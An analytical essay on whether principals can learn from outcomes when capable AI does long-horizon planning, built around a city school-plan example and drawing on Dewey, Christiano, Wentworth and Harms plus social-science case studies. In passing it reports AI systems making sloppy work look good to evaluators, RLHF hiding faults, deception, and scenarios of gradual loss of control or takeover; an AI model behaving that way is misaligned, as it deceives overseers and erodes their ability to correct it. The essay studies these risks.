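# Can people tell whether a highly capable AI delivered what they wanted?

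## What outcome feedback is and how people use it to revise their goals

Outcome feedback is what a person or organisation learns from the real consequences of a piece of work, rather than from how the work looks on delivery. A restaurant owner who commissions a new menu from a consultant can read it the day it arrives, and she may like it very much. Over the following months, she finds out whether her customers enjoy the food and come back. The owner is a principal, meaning a person or body that has someone else do work on its behalf. When an AI system does the work, the principal may be a patient, a company, a research institute or a city government.

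Principals use outcome feedback to correct the work and sometimes to revise their own goals. Suppose the new menu fills the restaurant every night, as the owner asked, and she discovers that she dislikes running a full restaurant and misses talking to her regulars. The consultant made no mistake. The owner asked for something she turned out not to want, and she may now try to run a smaller, quieter place. This is goal revision, which means changing what one is trying to achieve rather than the means of achieving it. People seem to have learned much of what they know about their own wants in roughly this way, in careers and friendships as well as in business.

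Outcome feedback matters to AI safety because AI systems can now take on strategic, scientific and policy work whose consequences unfold over years, and according to one argument, handing over such work removes the feedback. To judge that argument, we need to know fairly precisely how the feedback works when people do receive it.

### A ten-year plan for a city's schools

Suppose a city council asks an AI for a ten-year plan to improve the city's schools. The council is the principal, and its instruction is "raise test scores". The councillors chose those words because the city publishes scores every year, anyone can use them to compare schools, and no councillor would prefer lower scores. But they have not settled what they want for the city's children. One councillor is thinking about jobs, another wants children to leave school still reading for pleasure, and many have only a feeling that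 the schools should be better.

The AI delivers a detailed plan with a budget, a hiring schedule, a reading programme for the youngest pupils and a longer school day. The plan adds hours of reading and mathematics, partly by cutting music and sport. The council can learn a good deal from the document itself, including whether the sums add up, whether the plan is legal and whether the teachers' union is likely to tolerate it. Outcome feedback begins only later, when the schools follow the plan and something happens to the children.

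### Four steps

The process by which a principal learns from outcomes is a loop, and it has four steps:

1. The principal acts, or has someone act for it.
2. It observes the result.
3. It compares the result with what it wanted.
4. It changes either the means or the goal, and then acts again.

Suppose that three years into the plan, reading scores have risen but mathematics scores have not. The council compares these results with its instruction and finds the plan half successful. It keeps the same goal but changes the means, paying for different mathematics textbooks and more mathematics tutors.

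Now suppose both sets of scores have risen, so nothing appears to need fixing. But the councillors have also visited some schools and talked to parents, and learned that the orchestras have closed and many nine-year-olds have begun to dread Monday mornings. Several councillors find that this matters more to them than the higher scores, so they reconsider the instruction itself. They might keep the scores as an aim and add a condition about music, or they might decide that scores were never the real goal and start an argument about what was.

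The comparison in step three is therefore ambiguous, because "what it wanted" can mean the goal the principal stated or what the principal turns out to care about once it sees the result. The two are the same in the mathematics case, so the stated goal is a good enough standard. They differ in the case of the closed orchestras, where a councillor who checked the result only against the instruction would have recorded a success. An observation that nobody had asked for when the plan began prompted the goal revision.

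### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön named two forms the fourth step can take. In single-loop learning, people change their methods to reach an existing objective. In double-loop learning, they change the objective. *What is Double-Loop Learning?* describes these as "doing things right" and "doing the right things", and illustrates them with a household thermostat. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Even if it does this faultlessly all winter, its readings can't show whether 68 degrees suits the people in the house or whether they should be heating the spare bedroom at all. The people have to judge that themselves.

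The council's switch to new mathematics textbooks is an example of single-loop learning, and its second thoughts about the orchestras are an example of double-loop learning. Single-loop learning is not inferior, because a council that reconsidered the purpose of schooling after every disappointing term would never follow a plan long enough to learn from it. People also tend towards single-loop learning. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a review of how human preferences form and change, cites a body of psychological research in which people often keep their goals and change the actions they use to reach them.

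A result alone does not show whether people should change their method or their goal. If attendance falls after a city council lengthens the school day, the council may have run the longer day badly, or a longer day may be the wrong goal for tired seven-year-olds. To find out which, the councillors need more information, for instance from families who keep their children at home, and they need to be willing to consider that their own instruction was wrong.

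### Dewey on testing ends

Argyris and Schön's distinction does not explain why people would need to pursue a goal to discover that it is mistaken. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) gave a reason to doubt that even a very thoughtful council could work out what it wants at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains his reason in some detail.

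Dewey treated a judgement that something is worth pursuing as a hypothesis: if one acted in this way, certain consequences would follow, and one would value them. People test it as they test other hypotheses, by acting and seeing what happens. It can fail in two ways. The consequences may not follow, in which case the plan was a poor means. Or they may follow as predicted and the person may not value them, in which case the problem is with the end. The council is therefore making two predictions, that its plan will raise scores and that it will be glad when they have risen, and it needs both to come true.

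Dewey also denied that people first fix an end and then look for the means. In one of the entry's examples, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow, her balance is poor, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. After working this out, she no longer much wants to go to the lake. Her question seemed to be about means, but considering it changed her end. Dewey thought it irrational to treat an end as settled before looking into what reaching it requires and what it brings about.

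The walker, though, changes her mind in imagination, without getting her feet wet. Dewey described deliberation as this kind of thought experiment. So people can sometimes revise their goals without outcome feedback. A careful councillor could have seen from the timetable that the orchestras were at risk. But Dewey insisted that argument and imagination can at best make a judgement of value plausible, and that people then have to see how they value the actual results.

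Another of Dewey's cases, a man buying a suit, partly explains why imagination falls short. The man has always put cheapness and durability ahead of style, but this suit is for job interviews, and he finds that he cannot decide by his usual priorities. Dewey's point was that people cannot say how much weight a quality deserves until they meet it in combination with others, in a particular object that they mean to use in a particular way. The councillors are in a similar position. All of them would have agreed at the outset that music and scores are both good things, but few of them could have said reliably how much music they would give up for how many points before they saw a school that had made the trade.

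A standard objection is that if people judge every end by its consequences, they need something to judge the consequences by, and either this judging never stops or it stops at whatever they happen to like. Dewey accepted that at any given moment people value some things they have not appraised, and that deliberation could not start otherwise. He added that they can appraise those things later, perhaps because of what they learn from acting on them now. Some philosophers will find this reply inadequate because it never arrives at a fixed standard. The four-step loop does not depend on who is right. Someone who believes there is one correct answer about what is good for children can still think that councillors get closer to it by watching how their policies affect children.

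### Changes of mind that outcomes did not cause

Psychological evidence partly supports Dewey. Kanwal and Tran collect findings from several disciplines suggesting that people form many of their preferences while acting, rather than simply recalling them. They draw on Dewey, on Jean Piaget's account of learning as a reorganisation that follows when events violate a person's expectations, and on later studies of how goals emerge while people work together on a practical problem. They conclude that developers should pay attention to how AI systems influence the way people's preferences develop over time, and should stop treating those preferences as a fixed target.

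The same review covers ways in which acting changes what people want, regardless of the consequences. After choosing between two options, people tend to rate the chosen one more highly and the rejected one less highly. Psychologists first attributed this to a wish to feel consistent. Later work found that it happens most often when the person's preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with, as the council's largely were. People who have already invested in a failing course of action are also more likely to persist with it, even when stopping would serve them better. A meta-analysis found this effect to be robust across economic decisions.

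After three years and a great deal of public money, the councillors may have grown fond of the plan partly because they chose it and paid for it. If they now say that high scores are what they always wanted, they may have learned this from the schools, or they may be defending their decision to spend the money. The two can look much alike from the outside. A change of goal is not evidence that the new goal is better, and it counts as learning from outcomes only if the outcomes helped cause it. Dewey says in *Democracy and Education*, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Dewey*, that for learning to occur, the person who acts must undergo the consequences, and the consequences must change that person.

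### Two kinds of feedback in AI development

AI developers rely on human feedback too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI to produce outputs that human raters prefer. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual version, in which raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers by how people would probably rank them, and then adjust the AI to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method arose for goals that are hard to specify, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and it is now one of several stages of training. A rater who compares two school plans this way judges how they read, before any school has tried either of them.

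Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps and learning from their use. OpenAI has given goal revision as one of its reasons for doing this. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) says a gradual transition allows people collectively to "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low". In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's commitment to "deploying systems iteratively, and learning from their interactions with the world" (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*).

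Iterative deployment produces outcome feedback because developers see what happens when people use a system. However, this feedback is mainly about the AI system and its effects on users and society. A council that wants to know whether it asked for the right thing from its schools needs feedback on its plan, which requires someone to look at the schools.

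## The argument that handing long-term work to AI removes this feedback

The council could learn from its plan because the trouble in its schools showed within three years, while there was still time to change course. Some AI safety researchers worry about work where that would not happen. An AI might design a pension reform or a national research strategy that reads very well on delivery. The consequences that would have changed people's minds might then take twenty years to appear, or might never come to anyone's attention. Pieces of the argument that people would end up stuck with the wrong goals appear in several essays and in the discussions beneath them. Put together, it has five premises:

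1. Principals start with goals they have not thought through.
2. They correct those goals largely by seeing results.
3. They give AI systems work whose results come late or stay hidden.
4. They cannot learn enough about the goal itself from any substitute for the results, such as a forecast or an expert review.
5. They make commitments that become hard to undo before the results arrive.

If all five are true, principals will sometimes bind themselves to goals they would have dropped had they seen the results in time. This could happen even if the AI is competent, has no malice, and does exactly what the council asked.

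The argument depends on all five of its premises being true, so it may be weaker than it looks. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true and the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). They are probably not independent, because good substitutes are hardest to find for work whose results are hidden, and this raises the figure somewhat.

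### What would refute each premise

The councillors who wrote "raise test scores" had plainly not thought their goal through. If they are unusual in this, the first premise is wrong. Researchers could test this by asking people who commission work what they want before it starts and again after the results are in. If the answers mostly stayed the same, that would be evidence against the premise, but only weak evidence if the people answering had spent years defending the plan.

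The second premise would be false if careful argument and imagination beforehand changed people's goals as much as living through the results does, and in the same direction. Dewey's walker, who gave up on the lake when she thought about the ditch and the bear, is a small example. The argument can still hold if there are many such cases, as long as people miss some mistakes about their goals when thinking ahead and discover them from the results.

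The argument also requires principals to hand over this kind of work, and there are already proposals to do so on a large scale. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Redwood wants such systems to have good judgement "even in domains with poor or non-existent feedback loops". The third premise would be false if most delegated work showed its results within weeks or months, as some strategic work does. A memo that nobody can judge on delivery may be easy to judge six months later, when its predictions have come true or failed. But experts may still disagree after two years about whether a theoretical idea is sound.

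Most proposed remedies are attempts to refute the fourth premise. To succeed, a substitute for the real outcome has to change people's goals in roughly the way that outcome later would. Accuracy alone is not enough, because the councillors might read a correct forecast that the orchestras will close and feel little until they visit a school that no longer has one. A reassuring report from the AI is an even weaker substitute, because according to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, current systems often make sloppy work look good on tasks that are hard to check.

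The fifth premise would be false if principals could usually stop or reverse a plan at modest cost after seeing the results. The council can dismiss its mathematics tutors fairly easily, but it cannot give a nineteen-year-old her primary schooling again. A record of how often governments and companies have reversed large plans after seeing the results would help show how common each case is. Without this premise, people who handed over long-term work would still learn, but learning would be slow and expensive.

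### From Bob's vote to what people want

Much of the argument goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Its first half describes how people might gradually lose control of society's direction without a sudden AI takeover. Christiano compares two tasks involving a voter called Bob. The first is to persuade him to vote for a candidate called Alice. One could try many messages and see which ones move him, or build a good model of Bob and use it to search for whatever would persuade him. These techniques suit any goal that people can measure easily and soon.

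The other task is to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice, which depends on whether electing her would help create the kind of society he wants. Christiano writes that this "can't be done by trial and error". Whoever helps Bob has to understand what they are doing and why it will lead to a good outcome. They can still use data to improve, but only if they understand what the data are evidence of.

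Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these tasks, because it lets people search through huge numbers of strategies for whatever scores well. He expects people to respond with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want, and to repair the proxies as they go wrong. He thinks the repairs will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and people will hand them to systems that also optimize for something easy to measure. There may never be a moment, he thinks, when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

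Bob, though, seems to know what kind of society he wants. He doesn't know whether Alice would help, and he might find out if he waited long enough. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, more clearly raises the possibility that people are mistaken about the goal itself. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive advanced AI if this loop works for AI too, so he looks for ways it might break.

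Sometimes the problems remain but people stop seeing them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers soon write programs that fail silently, and the customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks RLHF does something similar, because training on human approval fixes some faults and makes the remaining ones harder to notice. In other cases nobody knows what to look for, as when the builder of a home fusion generator never asks whether it could become a bomb. Harm can also take decades to show, as it did with leaded petrol. Consulting experts may not solve the problem, because people then have to judge the experts, and those who can't tell a good expert from a bad one can't improve their choice by trying several.

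Wentworth takes his most fundamental reason from Christiano. He quotes the passage about Bob at length and draws a broader conclusion from it. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. He argues that working out what people want is a central part of that problem, whereas people in other fields usually have a pretty good idea of what they want, and that "Trial and error doesn't suffice for figuring out what we want."

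Wentworth's claim is stronger than the five premises require. It is compatible with the premise that people correct their goals largely by seeing results, if trial and error is usually necessary for figuring out what they want but not enough. The councillors had to visit the schools, but the visits would have taught them little if they had refused to ask what schooling was for. Anyone who accepts Wentworth's claim should expect trouble even when results arrive promptly, whereas the five premises imply trouble only when results are late or hidden, so they are easier to test.

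In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, disputes Christiano's starting point. He points out that an AI with a detailed understanding of the world does not have to work by trial and error. Developers would probably train it to reason well on tasks with quick feedback and then transfer that skill to tasks with slow feedback. This seems a good reply to the worry that AI will be bad at long-term work, but it does much less to solve the council's problem. A more capable AI gives the councillors more reason to hand over their ten-year plans, and they may still have to wait to find out how they feel about the results.

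### How many chances to revise

Waiting matters partly because it limits how many times the principal can revise the plan. Let *T* be the time until the principal can no longer change the plan, and *d* the delay between acting and seeing the result. A principal that waits for each result before revising gets at most *T*/*d* revisions, rounded down. Suppose the city's plan becomes permanent after ten years, because by then the city has sold the old buildings and signed long contracts.

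| Delay before results | Revisions possible in ten years | Decisions made before the first result, at 5 a year | The same, at 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 | about 1 | about 12 |
| 4 years | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 12 years | 0 | all 50 | all 500 |

With a delay of three months, the council can make many mistakes about its goal and still reach a sensible result. With a delay of four years, it has two chances to correct them, in years four and eight. With a delay of twelve years, it learns what was wrong two years too late to fix it.

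AI matters most in the last column. If an AI lets the council plan ten times as fast, the council will make 200 decisions instead of 20 before it sees the effects of the first one, because the children still take just as long to grow up.

Whether that is worse depends on how the decisions are related. With a four-year delay, the council sees the results of everything it decided in the first six of the ten years, which is 60 per cent of its decisions whether it makes 5 a year or 50. If the decisions are separate, the faster council makes more mistakes but also learns from more of them. The danger is greater when decisions build on one another. A longer school day leads to new bus contracts, which lead to new library hours, and a mistaken goal behind the first decision can shape the next 199. Speed might also shorten *T*. If AI planning lets the city sell its buildings and sign its contracts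 in three years instead of ten, and the delay is still four years, the council gets no revisions.

*T*/*d* is only a rough estimate of how many chances the council gets to revise. It may be too high, because a single year's test scores can rise or fall for many reasons, and the council may need several results to justify one revision. It may also be too low, because some effects show up early. Nine-year-olds can dread Monday mornings long before any of them looks for a job, and a council that watches for such signs gets more chances to revise.

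### Constitutions and children

People have always made long-term decisions with little feedback. They have written constitutions for future generations and raised children without knowing what sort of adults they would become. If the five premises imply that AI will leave people stuck with bad goals, they may also seem to imply that people have been stuck with bad goals for thousands of years.

Tobias Baumann raised a version of this objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. Organisations already pursue what is easy to measure, he wrote, and advanced AI might make this perennial problem better or worse. He also expected a generally intelligent system to be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano answered that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, since machine learning largely consists of methods that "try a bunch of things and do more of what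 works". He agreed that AI need not work this way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, asked whether the catastrophe was already under way. He thought civilisation had little ability left to get anything that a short feedback loop could not measure.

People in the historical cases got more feedback than the objection implies. Parents see their children every day, and many stop the violin lessons after watching a child hate them for two years. Americans banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919, lived with the ban, and repealed it in 1933.

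The forum user Grue_Slinky offers another precedent in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever menu the computer produced. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

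Dantzig applied a powerful new method to a badly specified goal, and no harm came of it because he could see the fault on the page before he ate anything. If the computer had chosen a pleasant diet that slowly damaged his kidneys, he would probably have kept eating it, so his story is weak evidence about plans whose faults take years to show.

Wentworth considers the related objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that it survived only because twentieth-century capabilities made it hard to wipe out the species. That may be right about extinction, but it leaves open whether people who act without feedback usually end up with goals they are glad of. Some constitutions have served people well for a long time, even though the people who wrote them saw few of the results. This is a reason to put less weight on the second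 premise, at least where people argued at length before acting and left room for amendment. It is less reassuring about a council that makes 50 decisions a year without discussing any of them at length.

### Feedback in degrees

Wentworth divides possible futures into those where iterative design works and those where it fails. Some readers of his essay thought this was a false choice because feedback varies in speed and informativeness, and a technique that improves it a little might be enough to let people correct their mistakes. Finding a better way to pose a problem may also make trial and error more workable in a field where it seemed hopeless.

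In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) imagines an AI about as capable as a thousand very clever people, more or less under control, and trained to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Its training has flaws. Harms thinks an extremely careful team would probably fail to improve it step by step until it was safely corrigible, but he doesn't think anyone can know that they would fail.

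Harms sorts Wentworth's reasons for failure into three groups and roughly estimates the probability that each would bring disaster: 25 per cent for a sudden jump in capability, 50 per cent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about what people want and how to measure it. He treats the three as independent and multiplies 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 to get about an 11 per cent chance of escaping them all. He describes this as thinking out loud, and the inputs are guesses. Still, he gives the highest probability to the group closest to the five premises, which is striking because he is arguing that failure is not certain.

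Harms is hopeful partly because people handle similar difficulties elsewhere. A teacher can't directly observe whether a pupil understands algebra, but can gather evidence from harder tests, essays and supervised exams. Harms suggests that a team could similarly use paraphrasing programs to remove some of the persuasive polish from an AI's philosophical writing, then have sceptical philosophers look for flaws in the arguments.

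In his reply beneath Harms's essay, Wentworth argues that fields that make progress mostly avoid this kind of difficulty rather than overcome it, for instance because enough customers can recognise a bad product. He says that fields without such help mostly stagnate or fake their progress. He also thinks that when people use something easy to observe as evidence about something hard to observe, they usually aren't measuring what they think they are, and may even change their beliefs in the wrong direction.

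The critics seem to me clearly right on the general point, which is already implicit in the revision counts, since two revisions are worse than forty but much better than none. The five premises therefore work better as questions of degree. The fourth, for example, becomes how much a principal can learn about its goal from a forecast or a review, and how soon. Wentworth's reply is a useful warning against counting every available signal as feedback. The council's test scores were easy to observe, but they rose while what several councillors cared about got worse.

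### AI that improves human reasoning

The third objection is that people could use AI itself to solve the problem. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented under Christiano's essay that the gradual loss of control it describes seems to depend on human reasoning staying only as powerful as it is now. People could use more capable AI systems to reason better, and he somewhat expected this to solve the problem by default. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought the in-between situations Christiano described would not last. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage from things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo it, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

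The commenter SoerenMind largely agreed that things would end at one extreme or the other, but saw a problem with the hopeful outcome. A partly aligned system may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to help with alignment. Asking for its help most plausibly works if people can check its solutions, and in that case supervising the AI would have been relatively easy anyway.

Christiano's comments to Shulman in the same discussion are less gloomy than his essay. His median expectation was that people would get AI systems to try to do what they want, at least well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even in cases where this failed, he expected that people would typically avoid the most overt disasters at first and have AI systems that helped defend them, though he thought AI progress would by then be so fast that a takeover might follow within roughly a year. He also described how things might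 go wrong if developers build AI systems to bring about outcomes that look acceptable to people on video. He thought that when things have gone badly wrong, the videos will still look fine, and the facts that would reveal the problem will be too complicated for people to understand. Better reasoning would not help much unless it extended to those facts.

SoerenMind's dilemma seems too simple when applied to what people want, because people often recognise a good point they would never have thought of themselves. A councillor who overlooked the orchestras might need only one sentence from an AI to see that they matter to her. If AI regularly helped people in this way before they committed themselves, there would be strong reason to doubt the fourth premise. The case is harder when she has heard every relevant consideration and still can't tell how she will feel about the trade after the city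 has lived with it for three years.

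## Results that come late and results that stay hidden

The councillor who can't yet tell how she will feel about the trade at least knows when to look. In three years, she can visit the schools. For much strategic and policy work, waiting would not be enough, because the result arrives mixed up with other things or nobody is in a position to see it. Feedback can go missing in four ways, and the city's school plan could suffer from all of them:

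1. Delay. The effect has not happened yet. The seven-year-olds in the longer school day won't look for jobs for another decade.
2. No attribution. The effect has happened, but the council can't tell which decision caused it. The city bought textbooks, hired tutors and lengthened the day in the same year, and then reading scores rose.
3. No comparison. Even if the council had changed only one thing, it could not see how the same children would have done without the change. Perhaps scores were rising everywhere.
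4. Unnoticed harm. The plan has left some people worse off and they don't know it. A girl who would have loved the cello, and never picked one up, has nothing to complain about.

Waiting solves the problem of late results, provided that someone is still watching and the council can still change course. But it tends to make the cause of those results harder to identify, since each year adds possible causes, such as a recession or a new head teacher. Unnoticed harm sometimes comes to light when it gets bad enough, but people can also live with it until they die. However long the council waits, it can't observe how the same children would have done without the plan. Researchers can often create a comparison, for instance by drawing lots to decide which schools start first, but they usually have to arrange this before the work begins.

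### Outputs and outcomes

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted the work of government agencies by what their managers can see. Outputs are the work that staff do, and outcomes are its effects on the world. Tavich (2017), in *Social sector productivity*, applied his scheme to New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development and placed one of its tasks in each category:

| | Outcomes visible | Outcomes hard to see |
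|---|---|---|
| Outputs visible | Production: paying income support to older people | Procedural: policy advice |
| Outputs hard to see | Craft: helping people towards employment | Coping: child protection |

Policy advice counts as procedural because the minister can read every page of it, but its effects are uncertain and hard to trace back to the advice. The AI's school plan is procedural too. Using AI might also move other work into this category. A manager doesn't see most of a social worker's conversations with families, but a ministry could store every message that an AI system sends them. The ministry would then see much more of the work without learning any more about whether the children were safe.

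Wilson warned readers to use his scheme "with caution", and Tavich encountered some of the reasons. Four categories are too few for a real ministry, and parts of one job can belong in different categories. For example, paying income support is routine, but preventing fraud in those payments takes considerable judgement. Outcomes also come in stages, and the early ones may be visible years before the final ones. The scheme also groups late outcomes with untraceable ones, which is a drawback for the council because waiting helps only with the late ones.

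The attribution problem is especially plain in policing. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, argued that police chiefs have no real measure of overall success, since a rise or fall in robberies isn't necessarily due to the police. He proposed that the police instead pick a particular problem in one neighbourhood, such as a bar with frequent brawls, act on it, and compare conditions before and after. To do this, they could perhaps survey residents or pay one of them to regularly count what happens on the street.

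This greatly narrows the possible causes, though a street can also improve for other local reasons. It also means measuring something different. Wilson accepted that a neighbourhood could get better while the city's crime rate got worse. The council could study one school in the same way and learn a lot about that school's mornings, but little about what kind of adults the pupils will become.

### Kind and wicked environments

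The psychologist Robin Hogarth used a similar distinction to explain why experience makes some people wise and others merely confident. In a kind learning environment, people get plenty of accurate feedback that connects outcomes to the right actions or judgements. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The blog post *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes his example of a meteorologist, who soon finds out whether her forecasts were right and can therefore develop reliable intuitions.

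Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York doctor who, early in the twentieth century, was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He did it by feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. Feedback came quickly and confirmed his diagnosis every time. He had no comparison group of patients whose tongues he hadn't touched, so another hundred cases would only have made him more confident. Hogarth and his co-authors make the general point that a larger sample may not help when it is systematically distorted.

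They explain such errors by separating the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they have learned. A personnel manager who hires only the high scorers on a test sees how they perform, but never sees the low scorers at work. If the people he hired also get excellent mentors, the test will look better than it is. His experience comes from a different setting from the one he wants to know about.

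The same mismatch can arise when a company decides how far to trust an AI. Suppose it tries the AI on tasks whose results it can see within a week, is rightly impressed, and then asks for a ten-year strategy. The AI may be just as good at strategy, as Ngo's argument about transferring skills from fast tasks to slow ones would suggest, but all of the company's own evidence comes from tasks with quick results.

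Kindness is a matter of degree in this framework, and strong random noise can make people's predictions worse in a kind environment than in some wicked ones. For example, a small school's test scores might vary randomly for years without systematically misleading anyone, but the council would still learn very little from them.

### Checking experts after the event

Philosophers who study expertise argue that people who can't judge an expert's reasoning can sometimes judge her results. A layman who knows no astronomy can't assess a prediction that a solar eclipse will cross his town on a given date, but he can look up that day and see whether it does. If the astronomer is right again and again, he has good reason to believe her next prediction, even though he can't follow her calculations. He can judge a mechanic in much the same way, by whether the car starts. He can also extend his trust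 to people trained by experts with proven records.

The council could therefore ask its AI for dated predictions and record how many come true. This would work well for results that are only delayed, such as "two of the five orchestras will close within three years". It would not work for the claim that pupils will be happier at thirty than they would have been under the old timetable, because no one can ever check how happy the old timetable would have made them. An AI with an excellent record on the first kind of claim may deserve some trust on the second, but we can't tell from the record how much.

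Such a record also takes time to build. If an AI's forecasts come due in ten years, the council has no score until then, and the developer will probably have replaced that AI several times by that point. The council would have to decide whether an old system's record is evidence about its successor. People face this difficulty with human experts too, but a good astronomer might stay in the job for forty years.

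### Leaded petrol

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth attributes a slow harm to leaded petrol. No laboratory test could have exposed that harm, because the test would have had to run for decades and at large scale. The fuel was in effect tested on the public. Companies began selling it in the United States in 1923, and drivers could hear the benefit almost at once because their engines stopped knocking. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

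The damage to children was invisible because it built up slowly, other things also affect how children learn, and no parent could compare a child with the same child raised in cleaner air. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had cost Americans alive in 2015 an average of 2.6 IQ points each, a loss too small for a person to notice.

Scientists had to look for the harm lead was doing to children. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a comparison of 58 children with high levels of lead in their baby teeth and 100 children with low levels. The high-lead group did worse on intelligence tests, and their teachers rated their classroom behaviour as worse. Nobody had assigned the children to different levels of lead, so other differences between their families might have explained part of the gap, but later studies strengthened the case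 that lead was harmful.

The sellers of leaded fuel had somewhat more reason to suspect its problems than Wentworth suggests by calling them nonobvious. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. Workers died while making the additive in the early 1920s, and some public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban, and in 1926 recommended further research. The authorities had a fairly good hypothesis about the harm but no result that would settle it, and they let sales continue while they waited. An AI that warned them in 1925 would have joined a debate that had already begun.

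### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The physician Richard Clarke Cabot believed that a steady adult friend could keep boys out of trouble, and he designed a programme in two Massachusetts cities to test this. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, describe how psychologists sorted 650 boys into pairs with similar families, health and temperaments. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would have a counsellor. From 1939, counsellors visited the chosen boys about twice a month, for an average of five and a half years. The counsellors tutored the boys, took them on trips, sent some of them to summer camp and advised their parents. The other boys got no special help. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs in 1942.

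Researchers checked criminal records in 1948 and again in 1956, and found no significant effect either time. By the second check, 107 of the treated boys and 95 of the others had convictions for serious crimes. Anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that the programme did nothing.

The criminologist Joan McCord followed the men into middle age. Her first report, *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978), contrasted the men's favourable view of the programme with what the records showed. By 1979, she had located 98 per cent of them. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) counted a man as having an undesirable outcome if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Of the treated men, 42 per cent had such an outcome, compared with 32 per cent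 of the others. If the groups are treated as independent samples of about 250 men each, the margin of error on that ten-point gap is roughly eight points either way, so the harm could have been slight or very large.

Most of the men remembered the programme fondly. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, McCord's son, who helped trace them, describes their memories of their counsellors as "overwhelmingly positive". Some told McCord's research assistant that they would otherwise have gone to prison. About two thirds felt the project had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995). McCord found the result so surprising that she redid the analysis from scratch.

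The men's judgment was reasonable, because none of them could compare his life with that of his counterpart who had grown up without a counsellor. McCord's figures also imply that about 32 of every 42 treated men whose lives went badly would have had a bad outcome anyway, and nobody can say which ones. A man in trouble therefore had little reason to blame his counsellor, and men who were doing well could credit theirs. Without the coin toss, asking the men for another thirty years would not have uncovered the harm.

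Comparing the groups formed by the coin toss could show that the programme as a whole did harm, but not which part was responsible. McCord at first suspected that counsellors had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to meet them. She later found some support for another explanation, that the boys had picked up bad habits from one another at summer camp. But the counsellors had chosen which boys went to camp, and they may have sent the ones already heading for trouble.

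The harm may have been smaller than it looked. Welsh and his co-authors mention a re-examination of the original data which found that the untreated boys were already slightly better off on 19 of 20 measures before the programme began. In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) followed the men into old age and found no significant difference in deaths. The treated men's risk of having died was 1.05 times that of the untreated men (95 per cent confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11).

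That follow-up looked only at deaths, so it doesn't change the earlier findings on crime and alcoholism. Even if the programme had no effect on average, the grateful men were mistaken as a group, unless it harmed other boys about as much as it helped them. The case is strong evidence that people can misjudge what an intervention did to them, but weaker evidence that mentoring boys is dangerous.

### Early gains in Tennessee

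Tennessee offers free pre-kindergarten classes to four-year-olds from poor families. Schools with more applicants than places made offers at random, and researchers at Vanderbilt University followed 2,990 of these applicants. They tested a smaller group individually. The children who had attended were ahead at the end of the pre-kindergarten year, but the others had caught up by the end of the next year.

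The children who had been offered places later fell behind the others. Durkin, Lipsey, Farran and Wiesen reported in 2022 that they scored lower on state tests from third grade through sixth grade. The gap was largest in sixth grade, when the children were about twelve. Those offered places had also been in more disciplinary trouble.

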